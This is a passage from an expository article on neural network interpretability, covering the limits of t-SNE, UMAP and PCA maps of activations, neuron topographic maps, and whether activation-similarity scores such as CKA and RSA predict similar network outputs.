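Adding 1,100 points far from the articles did not degrade the clusters at all, but this is a side effect of t-SNE pulling outliers in. The affinities p(j|i) of each input i add up to 1, however far away its neighbours are, so after step 3 an outlier's total affinity is at least 1/(2n), half the average for all inputs. On the map, affinity shrinks towards zero as a point moves away, so t-SNE matches the outlier's affinity by bringing it closer.

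Bergam and colleagues give a limit on how extreme an outlier can appear on a t-SNE map. They measure this by dividing the gap between the outlier and the other points by the diameter of those other points, or by 1 if the diameter is smaller. On a map of many points, this ratio cannot exceed about 3.27, however extreme the outlier was in the data. In their experiments the ratio rarely exceeded 0.2, and some outliers ended up in the middle of the other points. UMAP tended to place outliers deep inside clusters.

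In a sample of 5,050 financial records, PCA separated most of the 50 fraudulent ones from the rest, while t-SNE mixed them together. Similarly, a t-SNE map may show a language model's extremely long first-token vectors as just another small cluster. PCA exaggerates these vectors, so the two methods are useful together.

### The case for careful use

Bergam and colleagues cite proofs from 2018 and 2019 that if the data contain roughly spherical clusters that are far enough apart, t-SNE produces a map with the same clusters. Strong clusters in a layer should therefore appear on the map, though the map can also show clusters that are weak in the layer. Real data often don't meet these conditions, and a 2021 study found data sets with well-defined clusters that t-SNE did not show properly, even after reasonable tuning.

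The insensitivity to a constant can also help. Independent noise in a very large number of neurons adds nearly the same amount to every squared distance, and t-SNE discards the part that all pairs share. Bergam and colleagues sampled two groups of points in 250 to 4,000 dimensions. As the number of dimensions grew, the distances became almost equal, but the map still showed both groups. In the toy layer, the map looks the same whether the four extra neurons reflect the peculiarities of single recordings or later layers use them to tell the sounds apart. In the first case, t-SNE would be right to ignore them. In the second, the map would hide the most important thing about the layer.

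In their 2025 review, de Bodt and colleagues defend neighbour maps as a tool for exploration. They report finding unexpected clusters of retracted papers with these maps, and say that suspicious clusters can reveal wrong labels or duplicated samples. On the four data sets they compared, t-SNE preserved the most nearest neighbours, while PCA and multidimensional scaling, which tries to keep all distances, were best at preserving overall distances. They warn that the distance between two clusters on a neighbour map does not indicate how far apart the clusters are in the data.

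t-SNE and UMAP can also split continuous data into separate clusters. In cells sampled over four months of development, t-SNE emphasised separate clusters and did not show the gradual change. In a map of human genetic data, a child whose parents come from different continents may appear inside one cluster instead of between two. Similarly, if a network layer represents a gradual change from one vowel to another, a map could misleadingly show the vowels as separate clusters. De Bodt and colleagues conclude that a two-dimensional map should suggest hypotheses, which researchers then test by other means. This use is consistent with the theorems, which are a strong reason not to treat a map as the result.

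### Speech frames in DeepSpeech2

In *Analyzing Hidden Representations in End-to-End Automatic Speech Recognition Systems*, Belinkov and Glass (2017) studied DeepSpeech2, a network that turns speech into letters. They ran sentences from TIMIT through it and collected more than 100,000 activation vectors per layer, one for each frame. They then grouped each layer's vectors into 500 clusters and used t-SNE to map only the cluster centres. They coloured each centre by the most common speech sound in its cluster.

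The input spectrograms gave fairly clean groups of centres with the same sound. The groups were harder to see in the early layers, reappeared in the fourth and fifth recurrent layers, and faded again in the last two. This mostly matched the accuracy of a separate classifier that identified the sound in each frame, which also rose through the recurrent layers, peaked at the fifth and then fell. But the classifier was more accurate on the first convolutional layer than on the spectrograms, even though the sounds were harder to pick out on that layer's map. The classifier is the better guide here because it used the full activation vectors and was tested on new recordings.

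The colours can also mislead. Each cluster was coloured by its most common sound, so a cluster could be coloured as "z" even if most of its frames contained other sounds. When Belinkov and Glass removed clusters in which the most common sound made up less than 10 to 20% of the frames, groups became easier to see in every layer. This is partly because the selection keeps the clusters that agree best with the labels.

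### Spaces in a small language model

In *Embryology of a Language Model*, Wang, Baker and colleagues (2025) made an unexpected finding with UMAP while following a language model with 3 million parameters through its training. They mapped susceptibilities rather than activations, describing each token by a vector of 16 susceptibilities, one for each of the units, called heads, that make up the model's attention. A susceptibility measures whether small changes to a head's weights that raise the model's overall error also tend to raise its error on that token. Tokens that depend on the heads in a similar way get similar vectors.

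Wang and colleagues mapped 260,000 tokens from 13 kinds of text. At the end of training, the map was a long, thin shape with a fin. The fin consisted of spacing tokens, such as spaces and line breaks, that followed other spacing tokens. The longer the run before a token, the further out it tended to lie. They take this as a sign that the model has learned to count spaces, although they can't yet explain how.

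A plot of the first three principal components hid the fin, even though those components explained 98.4% of the variance. Its tokens were packed into the middle of a larger cloud. Neighbour relations can therefore reveal a pattern that the highest-variance components miss. A linear method might still have revealed the fin if more components had been plotted, because Wang and colleagues locate the missing information in the fourth component and beyond. They found that another group, of tokens containing digits, becomes visible in the fifth.

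To check their UMAP results, they varied the number of neighbours from 15 to the equivalent of 8,000 and kept only the features that appeared on every map. They also trained three more copies of the model from different starting weights. All three had a spacing fin, though in two it developed differently. Most usefully, they averaged the original 16 numbers over tokens with at least a given number of preceding spaces. The averages changed as the number of spaces grew, so the pattern doesn't depend on UMAP. It may depend on how the model splits text into tokens, since many spaces become separate tokens.

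### When two maps agree

Wen, Zhu and colleagues rely on agreement between methods in *The Shape of Addition* (June 2026). They had the language model Qwen3-4B solve 10,000 problems that each added three long numbers. They recorded the final layer's 2,560-entry activation vector just before the model wrote the fifth digit of the answer.

On the UMAP map, the vectors formed ten clusters, one for each digit that the model wrote. Each cluster contained three strips, one for each possible carry (0, 1 or 2) from the column to the right. Mistakes were mostly in the sparse areas between clusters. t-SNE showed the same arrangement. The PCA plot showed only the digit clusters, and its two components explained 9.8% and 8.2% of the variance, 18% in total.

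Agreement between UMAP and t-SNE makes some errors unlikely, such as an unlucky starting position or a quirk in one program, but it is weaker evidence that the structure belongs to the model than Wen and colleagues claim. The two methods work similarly, pulling nearest neighbours together and pushing everything else apart. In tests by Bergam and colleagues, both drew strong clusters from impostor data and were unstable when distances were nearly equal. If the strips were barely separate in the full layer, both methods could easily exaggerate the separation in the same way. The evidence for the digit clusters is stronger because PCA shows them too.

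PCA's failure does not imply that the structure is non-linear, although they also read it that way. A linear probe might still separate the three carries in the full layer.

The better evidence in the paper comes from distances between full 2,560-entry vectors rather than from a map. For inputs whose digits in the current column have the same sum, the model should write successive digits as the carry rises from 0 to 1 to 2. Wen and colleagues measured the cosine distance from each vector to the centre of the middle group and plotted it against the carry potential, the exact amount coming from the columns to the right before rounding down (1.51, for example, gives a carry of 1). For nearly all column sums, the distance fell as the potential approached the middle group and then rose again. The exceptions involved the step from 9 to 0, where the digits are not neighbours in the layer.

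This confirms the order of the groups in the full layer. It is weaker evidence that the strips are separate, since a smooth path with no gaps would also produce a V-shaped curve. A silhouette score for the three carries, computed from the original vectors, would help distinguish separate strips from a smooth path.

### Placing neurons instead of inputs

A researcher can also transpose the activation matrix and map the neurons, to draw a group profile like the coloured scalp maps used in electroencephalography (EEG). EEG readings form patches of colour because the electrodes have positions on the head. Neurons in most layers have no such positions, so the researcher has to arrange them first.

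In *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks for Speech Recognition with Learned Topographic Filter Maps*, Krug and Stober (2019) arranged a speech recogniser's filters during training. They assigned each layer's filters to a grid, such as 16 by 16 for 256 filters, and added a term to the training objective that rewarded similar weights within every 3-by-3 neighbourhood. They report that this hardly affected the network's performance. The profiles of speech sounds on the grid were hard to read until Krug and Stober averaged each value with its neighbours. Such smoothing creates patches in any arrangement, so smoothing a shuffled grid in the same way would be a useful comparison.

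For three speech sounds, Krug and Stober then found the most active patch and computed inputs that would activate its filters as strongly as possible. These inputs showed no pattern typical of the sound. Many other patches also responded, and Krug and Stober concluded that the features were still spread over too much of the grid.

Krug, Ratul and colleagues (2022), in *Visualizing Deep Neural Networks with Topographic Activation Maps*, arrange the neurons after training, so their method works for any existing network. They compute a profile for every group of inputs, describe each neuron by its values across all the groups, and place neurons with similar values close together. Each neuron keeps the same position for every group, and only the colours change: red for above-average activity, blue for below-average activity, and white for no difference. Interpolation fills the gaps between neurons.

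In the toy layer, neuron 1 has the values (2, 2, −2, −2) for "a", "e", "t" and "p", and neuron 3 has the opposite values. These two neurons belong at opposite ends of the map, with neuron 2 between them. The maps for "a" and "e" are red at neuron 1's end and blue at neuron 3's, and the colours are swapped for "t" and "p". A reader can see that "a" resembles "e" more than it resembles "t" without knowing what any neuron detects.

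Krug and colleagues compared 11 ways of arranging the neurons. PCA, t-SNE and UMAP work as already described, but on neurons instead of inputs. A self-organising map assigns neurons to the cells of a grid in which neighbouring cells learn similar values. A graph layout links the most similar 7.5% of pairs and treats the links as springs. Particle swarm optimisation moves the neurons under two forces, one that pulls similar neurons together and one that spreads all the neurons evenly. Each of the other five methods starts from one of the first five layouts and then applies only the spreading force.

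Spacing the neurons evenly matters because interpolation also colours the empty areas. The plain t-SNE layout had gaps around a cluster of very active neurons, and interpolation filled the gaps with red, which made most of the layer look active.

### How good are the neuron maps?

Krug and colleagues tested the layouts on a 128-neuron layer of a small network that recognises handwritten digits. They blurred each map and measured how much it changed, since a map with smooth patches changes little. They also counted the patches and measured their size. In the dissertation, Krug added a score that favours large patches with simple outlines, and calculated each layout 100 times. UMAP with spreading had the best average, followed by t-SNE with spreading. In a convolutional network, PCA with spreading did slightly better on average, but Krug preferred UMAP with spreading because it worked well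 for both types of network. Computing 100 layouts took about 43 minutes with UMAP and almost five hours with t-SNE.

The scores varied a lot between repetitions, even for the layouts that started from PCA, which gives the same positions every time. Krug suspects that the spreading step causes this variation. Two maps of the same layer can therefore differ even when the network has not changed, so researchers should compare groups only on the same layout.

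These scores measure how tidy a map looks, and a tidier map can be less informative. In convolutional networks, each filter produces many values, and the researcher has to reduce them to one colour. Taking the highest value turned most of the map red. The map then scored very well even when the neurons were placed at random, but it showed almost no difference between the digits. Maps made from badly aligned images also scored slightly higher than maps made from aligned ones, probably because the blurred averages contained less detail.

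Krug and colleagues also demonstrated the maps on labelling errors they had introduced. In one trial they systematically changed labels in the test part of Fashion MNIST, a collection of small pictures of clothing, and in another they put the errors in the training data. The two kinds of error should look different, because a wrong training label can change what the network learns. A wrong test label doesn't affect the network, so a mislabelled test picture should still produce the activity typical of its true class. Introducing errors is a reasonable first test of whether a map can reveal a known problem, but it doesn't measure how often someone would notice an unknown one, especially in speech or sensor data, where nobody can confirm a suspected error by looking at a picture.

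### Checking a map

The easiest check is to repeat the calculation with different random starts. This can expose an accidental arrangement, as in the repeated UMAP plots of LLaMa's activations, but not an error that every run shares. Changing the perplexity or the number of neighbours tests more, because it changes which relations the method is set to preserve. A value that is too small can split one group into several false clusters.

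Trustworthiness measures how many of the neighbours on the map are false. For n inputs and k neighbours it is:

T = 1 − [2 / (nk(2n − 3k − 1))] Σᵢ Σⱼ (r(i, j) − k)

The inner sum runs over inputs j that are among the k nearest to i on the map but not in the layer. The rank r(i, j) is 1 if j is the nearest input to i in the layer, 2 if it is the second nearest, and so on, so a false neighbour lowers the score more the further it is from i in the layer. A perfect map scores 1. A random map scores about 0.5 if k is small compared with n, so high scores are less impressive than they look. In the addition study, with k = 50, the scores were 0.863 for PCA, 0.991 for t-SNE and 0.995 for UMAP. The higher scores for t-SNE and UMAP are expected, since both methods are designed to preserve neighbours.

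Trustworthiness counts false neighbours but not lost ones. A map that splits a group in two can still score well, so researchers use a companion measure, continuity, to detect such splits. Both measures depend on k. *Why Can't I See My Clusters?* (van der Hoorn, Arleo and Paulovich, 2025) points out that nobody has settled how k should relate to the perplexity or number of neighbours used to make the map.

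One proposal is to check the affinities before making a map. For inputs with known labels, precision is the share of an input's total affinity that goes to inputs with the same label. Recall is the share of same-label inputs that it is linked to. In the toy layer at a perplexity of 2, each sound has a precision of 0.77 when the labels are vowel and plosive. If precision is low, the affinities already mix the groups, and a map based on them is unlikely to separate them. If precision and recall are both high but the clusters don't appear, the problem is probably in how the map was drawn. Precision tends to be highest for very small neighbourhoods, so it needs to be read alongside recall.

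None of these measures would detect an impostor. Adding 1,000 to the squared distances in the toy layer changes neither the ranks nor the affinities, so the map's trustworthiness and precision stay the same. The difference is visible only in the original distances. De Bodt and colleagues advise against clustering the points on a two-dimensional map. Researchers can cluster the full activation vectors instead, as Xu and colleagues did for voices.

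Real groups can have a low silhouette score in the original space, because noise in many neurons lowers it. It helps to compare the score with those of other groupings. In the enlarged toy layer, grouping the sounds into vowels and plosives scores only 0.015, but the other two ways of pairing them score −0.007 and −0.008. With real data, shuffling the labels gives a chance baseline for the score.

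## Whether similar activations mean similar decisions

A map or a score can describe a layer's activations accurately and still be misleading about how the network uses them, because later layers may rely on small differences that hardly affect either. To find out how much this matters, researchers compare the activations of two networks and, separately, their outputs.

### Functional similarity

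Functional similarity is how closely two networks' outputs agree for the same inputs. It is easier to measure than similarity between activations because outputs have fixed meanings. If the third output stands for "t" in one speech recogniser, a researcher can make sure it stands for "t" in the other. Klabunde and colleagues point out that the invariances needed to compare hidden layers would be harmful when comparing outputs. For example, a score that ignores the order of neurons would treat a network that is certain of "t" as equivalent to one that is certain of "p".

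For classifiers, three measures are common:

- **Accuracy difference** is the gap between the shares of inputs that the two networks classify correctly.
- **Disagreement** is the share of inputs for which they predict different classes.
- **Jensen–Shannon divergence** compares the probabilities they give to all classes. For probabilities p and q with average m = (p + q)/2, it is ½ KL(p‖m) + ½ KL(q‖m), where KL is the relative entropy that t-SNE also uses.

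Accuracy difference is the crudest of the three. Two networks that each get 10% of the inputs wrong have an accuracy difference of zero, but they may disagree on as many as 20% of the inputs. Disagreement misses differences in confidence. If one network gives "a" a probability of 90% and "e" 10%, while the other gives them 60% and 40%, both predict "a", but their Jensen–Shannon divergence is 0.09 bits, on a scale from 0 for identical probabilities to 1 for no overlap.

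### Which conclusions follow

If two networks had identical activations in their last hidden layers for every input, and their output layers had the same weights, their outputs would be identical. So if their outputs differ, either their output layers have different weights or their activations differ in at least one hidden layer, though the outputs alone aren't enough to identify which layer.

Two networks can produce the same outputs from different activations. Multiplying neuron 2 of the toy layer by ten gave a linear CKA of only 0.33 with the original layer, but dividing one later weight by ten restores the original outputs exactly. Klabunde and colleagues add that networks that agree on one set of inputs may disagree on others. They can agree because the test inputs are easy, but disagree on unusual ones.

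A high similarity score does not imply equal outputs either. Suppose a second network has the toy layer's neurons 1 and 3 but lacks neuron 2. Its activations are (4, 0) for both "a" and "e", and (0, 4) for both "t" and "p". No later layer can tell "a" from "e", however long anyone trains it. Yet the linear CKA with the original layer is:

1,024 / √(1,025 × 1,024) = 0.9995

As before, neuron 2 varies too little to affect CKA much. Other scores do no better. CCA is 1 because the reduced layer has only one independent direction left to match. The overlap of nearest neighbours is also 1 for k = 1 because "e" is still the closest sound to "a".

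| Change to the toy layer | Linear CKA with the original | Output of the later neuron |
|---|---|---|
| Neuron 2 times ten, later weight divided by ten | 0.33 | Unchanged |
| Neuron 2 missing | 0.9995 | 0 for every sound |

The later neuron used to respond to "e" and "p" but responds to nothing without neuron 2, so the two networks make different decisions on half of the sounds. A one-dimensional PCA projection loses the same decision even though it keeps 97% of the variance.

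### An easy feature and a hard one

The toy layer was built to make this point, so it doesn't show whether training produces such layers. *Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) tested this with a four-layer network. The network received 32 inputs, each 0 or 1, and had two outputs. The easy output was the value of one input. The hard output was 1 if an odd number of four other inputs were 1, and 0 otherwise. The remaining 27 inputs were noise.

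In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) studied a network trained to output two features of its input, one easy and one hard. By the end of training, the network got both outputs right for every input in a held-out test set. Both outputs depended on the last hidden layer in the same way, each through a single weighted sum of its activations. If the variance in those activations reflected importance to the network's decisions, the two features should have explained similar shares of it. Lampinen and colleagues measured these shares by using linear regression to predict the activations from the value of each feature. The easy feature explained over 50% of the variance, and the hard one only around 5%.

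The first two principal components showed two distinct clusters, one for each value of the easy feature, with the values of the hard feature mixed together in both. Anyone who saw only this plot would conclude that the network had learned a very simple task, but the hard feature appeared in higher components. Looking at neurons one by one would not have helped much, because even those that carried information about the hard feature usually varied more with the easy one.

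The imbalance also distorts comparisons between networks. Lampinen and colleagues used RSA to compare networks trained on both tasks with networks trained on only one. The two-task networks looked very similar to the easy-task networks and very different from the hard-task networks, although they performed both tasks. The toy layer shows the same effect. Its CKA is 0.9995 with the vowel-consonant difference alone and 0.03 with neuron 2 alone.

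In a second comparison, the activations of networks trained on several hard tasks were less similar to each other than to those of networks trained on several easy tasks with the same inputs, even though the hard-task networks all computed the same thing. This result is harder to explain by variance alone.

### Why the easy feature dominates

Learning order explains part of the imbalance. The network learned the easy feature almost immediately, but that feature's share of the variance kept growing long afterwards, especially while the network was learning the hard one. When Lampinen and colleagues trained the hard feature to completion before the easy one, the gap narrowed, but the easy feature still accounted for more of the variance.

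The other part is that a network can compute a non-linear feature in several ways. Take a smaller version of the hard task, with an output of 1 if exactly one of two inputs is 1. One network could use a neuron for "at least one input is 1" and another for "both are 1", then subtract the second from the first. A different network could use one neuron for "only the first is 1" and another for "only the second is 1", then add them:

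| Inputs | First network's activations | Second network's activations | Output of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | (0, 0) | (0, 0) | 0 |
| 0, 1 | (1, 0) | (0, 1) | 1 |
| 1, 0 | (1, 0) | (1, 0) | 1 |
| 1, 1 | (1, 1) | (0, 0) | 0 |

The first network gives identical activations to the two middle rows, and the second gives identical activations to the top and bottom rows. The two networks' outputs always match, but the linear CKA between their activations is only 0.20, and RSA with Euclidean distances is −0.79. No function of one layer's activations can reproduce the other's, because each layer discards information that the other keeps. The easy feature has no such alternative encodings, because all the simple ways of encoding it are linear transformations of each other.

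To allow for these alternatives, Lampinen and colleagues repeated the regression using every combination of the inputs relevant to the hard feature, which covers any way of encoding it. With this regression, the easy feature still accounted for much more variance than the hard one when the network had learned both together. The gap disappeared only when the network had learned the hard feature first, and in some of those cases the hard feature accounted for slightly more variance than the easy one.

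These were small networks and artificial tasks, but the researchers found similar imbalances in transformers and image networks. Features that were more common, or that a transformer had to output earlier, also accounted for more variance. But some combinations of network, task and training method weakened or reversed the pattern.

A different score would not easily solve the problem. Lampinen and colleagues note that cosine similarity, which depends less obviously on variance, gave similarly biased results. CCA gives every direction equal weight, which would overcorrect, because a layer that feeds only two outputs can have at most two directions that affect them.

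### Encrypted activations

Homomorphic encryption, which calculates with encrypted data without decrypting it, separates activations from computation much more completely. A simple cipher shows how this can work for addition. It encrypts a digit by adding a secret digit and keeping only the last digit of the result. With secret digits 7 and 9, 3 and 4 become 0 and 3. Someone who doesn't know the secret digits can add the encrypted digits and get 3. The owner of the secret digits then subtracts 7 and 9, adds 10 until the result is a digit again, and gets 7, the sum of 3 and 4.

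Fully homomorphic encryption allows any sequence of additions and multiplications on encrypted data. Every intermediate result is encrypted, and decrypting it gives the result of the same step in the ordinary calculation. Lampinen and colleagues use this to show that a system can compute with information that no simple analysis of its internal states would reveal. A linear probe would find nothing, and similar inputs need not have similar encrypted forms.

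This proves that such a system is possible, but it is not evidence that trained networks resemble one. Homomorphic encryption is too slow for many practical uses. Lampinen and colleagues suggest that similar practical constraints may lead both brains and networks to use simpler formats.

They conclude that analyzing activations can give some understanding of a network. The easy feature does affect the output, and the two-task network resembles the easy-task network because the two share part of their computation. But this understanding may be incomplete, because a researcher who doesn't already know about a weakly represented feature could easily miss it. They compare this to looking for lost keys only under the streetlight. Agreement between many networks can be misleading for the same reason, if the networks mainly share the easiest features.

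### An elephant in the hidden layer

Lampinen's experiments examined what training tends to produce. Braun, Grant and Saxe (2025), in *Not all solutions are created equal*, asked how much freedom a hidden layer has once its outputs are fixed. They studied networks with two layers of weights and no non-linear function, which are simple enough for exact proofs:

ŷ = W₂W₁x

Here x is the input, W₁x is the hidden layer's activation vector, and W₂ maps that vector to the output ŷ. As Raghu and colleagues argued, W₂ can undo any invertible linear map of the hidden layer. The hidden layer can also carry parts of the input that are irrelevant to the task, as long as W₂ cancels them out, so the hidden layers of two networks with the same outputs need not be linear transformations of each other.

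In one example, a network had to learn where items belong in a hierarchy. Braun and colleagues chose weights that solved the task perfectly but arranged the hidden activations in the shape of an elephant. The distances between items were then unrelated to the hierarchy, so a representational similarity analysis (RSA) of this layer would reflect the elephant shape instead.

In another experiment, the weights drifted at random among settings that solved the task perfectly. The RSA score between two drifting networks fluctuated unpredictably, whether or not the networks computed the same function. A linear decoder trained on the initial activations soon stopped working, even though the network's output never changed.

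The result also holds for non-linear networks, with a slightly weaker guarantee. Braun and colleagues trained a ReLU network with 1,024 hidden neurons on handwritten digits, then altered it until its hidden activations for 1,024 images together formed a picture of two elephants. The predicted digit stayed the same for every training image, though the probabilities could change. Other alterations preserved the outputs exactly but still changed how similar the hidden activations were for different inputs. For example, a researcher can add neurons with arbitrary activations and give them outgoing weights of zero.

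### Noise that restores the link

Ordinary training seems unlikely to produce an elephant, so something must favour more orderly solutions. Braun and colleagues proved that, in their linear networks, robustness to noise in the weights is enough to do this, but good performance on new data and robustness to noise in the inputs are not.

A network with a single hidden neuron shows why. Suppose its task is to output its input unchanged, so the product w₂w₁ has to be 1. It could use w₁ = w₂ = 1, or w₁ = 10 and w₂ = 0.1. Noise added to the input passes through both versions unchanged, so it gives no reason to prefer either. Now add small random errors δ₁ and δ₂ to the weights. For an input of 1, the output error is approximately:

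w₂δ₁ + w₁δ₂

Only the first version is robust, because when both errors have a standard deviation of 0.1, its output error has a standard deviation of about 0.14, compared with 1.00 in the second version.

For larger linear networks, the extra error from input noise depends only on the product W₂W₁, so minimising it does not determine the hidden activations. The extra error from weight noise, with the noise suitably scaled, is proportional to ‖W₁X‖² + ‖W₂‖², where X contains all the inputs. The first term is the total size of the hidden activations and the second is the size of the output weights. Minimising this sum removes everything irrelevant to the task from the hidden layer and determines the activations up to rotation and reflection. The training data then determines all distances between the inputs' hidden activations, so researchers can again learn something about the task from a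 score such as RSA or CKA.

Braun and colleagues suggest that networks may come close to this condition when training favours small weights. Their digit network, which started from small weights, had hidden activations that reflected the digits before they altered the network. The link is still imperfect, because minimising the size of the weights, rather than the size of the activations and output weights, generally gives different distances between inputs for the same function.

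### Nearly equal outputs

The elephant network has hidden directions that the output ignores. Without such spare directions, equal outputs are much more informative. Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025), in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?*, studied the last hidden layer of models that compute the probability of each label y like this:

p(y | x) ∝ exp(f(x) · g(y))

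Here f(x) is the activation vector for input x, and g(y) is a vector of output weights for label y. Many classifiers work this way, and so do language models, whose labels are the possible next tokens. Earlier work proved that if two such models give exactly the same probabilities for every input, their activations are linear transformations of each other. The theorem requires the activation vectors and the label vectors to each span the whole layer, so that no direction goes unused. GPT-2 has enough labels for this, since it has about 50,000 tokens and at most a few thousand dimensions.

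Trained models never match exactly, and Nielsen and colleagues proved that a near match guarantees very little. An example with two neurons and four labels shows how. In the first model, the vectors for labels A, B, C and D point east, north, west and south. In the second, B and C are swapped. In both models, each input's activation vector has length 1 and points in the same direction as the vector for its correct label.

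If the label vectors have length 10, both models give the correct label a probability of about 99.99%. The relative entropy between their outputs is 0.0005, and it shrinks towards zero as the label vectors get longer. But A and C are opposite each other in the first model and neighbours in the second, so no linear map can turn one set of activations into the other. Linear CKA stays at 0.5 however closely the outputs match.

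The models differ only in how they divide the tiny remaining probability among the wrong labels. Relative entropy gives these differences almost no weight. Nielsen and colleagues therefore defined a stricter distance based on the logarithms of the probabilities, and proved that if this distance is at most ε, the dissimilarity between the activations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of dimensions. The bound becomes looser as layers get wider, so for a wide layer it guarantees similar activations only if the distance is extremely small.

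The problem also occurs in practice. Nielsen and colleagues trained models on CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs in ten classes. Some models that performed about equally well had substantially different activations. In experiments with artificial data, wider networks had more similar activations and also more similar outputs, as measured by the stricter distance.

### When similar activations do guarantee something

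The strongest result in favour of activation scores relies on a stricter requirement than the usual scores. In *Bridging Functional and Representational Similarity via Usable Information*, Almudévar and Ortega (2026) call two layers representationally similar if each can be reconstructed from the other using an allowed kind of map, such as a linear one. They proved that such layers support the same predictions on every task whose answer depends only on the input.

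If a map s turns the first layer's activations Z₁ into the second layer's activations Z₂ without error, any classifier h that works on Z₂ also works on the converted Z₁, because h(s(Z₁)) = h(Z₂). The same argument works in the other direction. Researchers call this kind of connection stitching, and Csiszárik and colleagues used it to join two networks.

The guarantee requires conversion in both directions. In the toy example, dropping neuron 2 converts the original layer into the reduced one, but nothing can convert it back. Almudévar and Ortega found that stitching between real layers also often worked better in one direction than the other, so testing one direction is not enough.

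They tested the theory on 58 image networks, making 12,459 comparisons between layers. For each pair of layers, they reconstructed each layer's activations from the other's and scored the worse direction as 1 minus the ratio of squared error to variance. As this score approached 1, the share of pairs that kept more than 95% of their accuracy after stitching approached 100%. Many pairs with low scores also kept their accuracy, so similar activations were sufficient but not necessary for similar performance.

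How close to 1 the score has to be depends on the task. The layer without neuron 2 can reconstruct 97% of the original's variance, but a classifier that has to name all four sounds would still drop from 100% accuracy to 50%, because it would have to guess within each pair. A classifier that only has to tell vowels from consonants would lose no accuracy. Only perfect reconstruction guarantees no loss on any task. Almudévar and Ortega found the same relation using photographs labeled with both 100 narrow classes and 20 broad ones. Layers were generally at least as interchangeable for the broad classes as for the narrow ones.

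The guarantee also concerns what later layers could do, which may differ from what they do. Two networks could have identical activations in one layer and still give different answers because their later weights differ.

The guarantee does not cover CKA or RSA, although they often follow the reconstruction score closely. When the conversion could only rotate and rescale the activations, the reconstruction score accounted for 94% of the variation in CKA and 91% in RSA, compared with 65% in SVCCA. Almudévar and Ortega therefore call these scores empirical proxies. They tested this relationship only in fully connected image networks, so it may not hold for transformers, speech or text.

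### Similar activations and shared algorithms

Two networks can give the same answers by different methods, and comparing their outputs won't reveal it. Sun and Toneva (2026), in *Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks*, tried to detect this from activations without first working out what either method is. They call their score congruity:

1. For each network, identify the parts that do not affect its behaviour on the task.
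2. Change those parts at random to make variants that should still use the same method.
3. Check whether a network's activations are closer to those of its own variant than to those of the other network.
4. Repeat with many variants. If a network is closer to its own variants only about half the time, the score is near 1 and the networks probably share a method. If it is nearly always closer to its own variants, the score is near 0.

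As the elephant illustrates, a single pair of networks may differ for reasons unrelated to the method. The variants address this by showing how much activations can differ when the method stays the same.

Sun and Toneva first tested the score on networks whose methods were known. The task was to decide whether a list of ten numbers contained each number from 1 to 10 exactly once. They wrote six programs for it, four based on sorting and two on counting, and made 100 networks from each. All 600 networks were at least 96% accurate, so accuracy could hardly distinguish them. Congruity was high between networks made from the same program. It averaged 0.43 between networks made from different sorting programs and 0.01 between those made from sorting programs and those made from counting programs.

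Sun and Toneva then tested language models on completing sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave the drink to". Earlier studies had found that GPT-2 models solve this task in one way and Pythia models in another. Average congruity was 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families and 0.13 between them. These results are encouraging, but they relied on the earlier studies to know which parts of the models could safely be changed. For a new task, somebody would have to find those parts first.

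They also proved bounds in both directions. Let d_act be the error in converting the two networks' activations into each other linearly, and d_method the distance between their methods. In simplified form:

(d_act − errors) / (L + 1) ≤ d_method ≤ d_act + κ₁ + κ₂ + errors

L measures how much a small change in the network's relevant parts can affect its activations. κ₁ and κ₂ measure how much networks that use the same method can differ. The error terms include the difference between the two networks' outputs. If κ₁ and κ₂ are large, similar activations are weak evidence of whether the methods match.

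The assumptions are demanding because, in every layer considered, one linear map must approximately predict the output from the activations, and another must approximately predict the activations from the output. A layer full of information that the output ignores, like the elephant, would not qualify. The bounds therefore apply most clearly to networks whose activations are closely tied to their outputs.

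### How well scores predict output differences

These proofs and constructed examples show what can happen, but not how often scores and outputs go together in practice. In *ReSi*, Klabunde, Wald and colleagues (2024) addressed that question with a benchmark of 24 similarity measures, 14 network designs and seven data sets. The data sets cover text, images and graphs, which consist of items and the links between them, such as papers that cite each other.

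One of the six tests used ten trained copies of a network that differed only in their random seed. For each of the 45 pairs, it measured the similarity of the last hidden layers and the Jensen–Shannon divergence between the outputs. If a similarity measure works, pairs with more similar activations should have more similar outputs. Another test replaced the divergence with the difference in accuracy. The table shows rank correlations for one network of each type, with the output test first and the accuracy test second. A value of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.

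| Measure | Graph (GraphSAGE) | Text (BERT) | Images (ResNet18) |
|---|---|---|---|
| PWCCA | 0.38 / −0.05 | −0.32 / −0.33 | 0.13 / −0.02 |
| SVCCA | 0.23 / 0.01 | 0.47 / −0.08 | 0.21 / 0.29 |
| Procrustes | 0.63 / 0.28 | 0.40 / −0.14 | 0.24 / 0.21 |
| RSA | 0.63 / 0.32 | 0.44 / −0.23 | 0.12 / 0.06 |
| Linear CKA | 0.58 / 0.27 | 0.48 / −0.06 | 0.30 / 0.36 |
| Distance correlation | 0.43 / 0.42 | 0.51 / −0.10 | 0.26 / 0.31 |
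| Shared neighbours (Jaccard) | 0.42 / 0.28 | 0.54 / 0.17 | 0.36 / −0.11 |

Distance correlation compares the centred tables of distances between inputs, and the Jaccard score is a variant of neighbour overlap.

Most measures predicted differences in output moderately well for the graph and text networks, and less well for the image network. Differences in accuracy were harder to predict, probably because two networks can make different mistakes and still have the same accuracy. For BERT, a higher PWCCA score even went with a larger difference in outputs.

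The graph column shows better results than are typical, because GraphSAGE on this data set had the highest correlation of the ten combinations of graph network and data set for both measures. Across all ten, the correlation between CKA and output similarity ranged from −0.25 to 0.58, with a median of about 0.15. For RSA, it ranged from 0.12 to 0.63, with a median of 0.20. The individual correlations are also uncertain because the 45 pairs aren't independent, as each network appears in nine of them.

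This is a difficult test for the measures because the ten copies had the same design and training data, so their outputs probably differed less than those of unrelated networks would. The benchmark also used only the last hidden layer, and results may differ for earlier layers.

No measure was best for every kind of data. Across all six tests, CKA ranked first for text, eighth for images and eleventh for graphs. For predicting outputs, Klabunde and colleagues recommend distance correlation for text, the Jaccard score for images and RSA for graphs. They found little to support the common practice of choosing a measure without justification.

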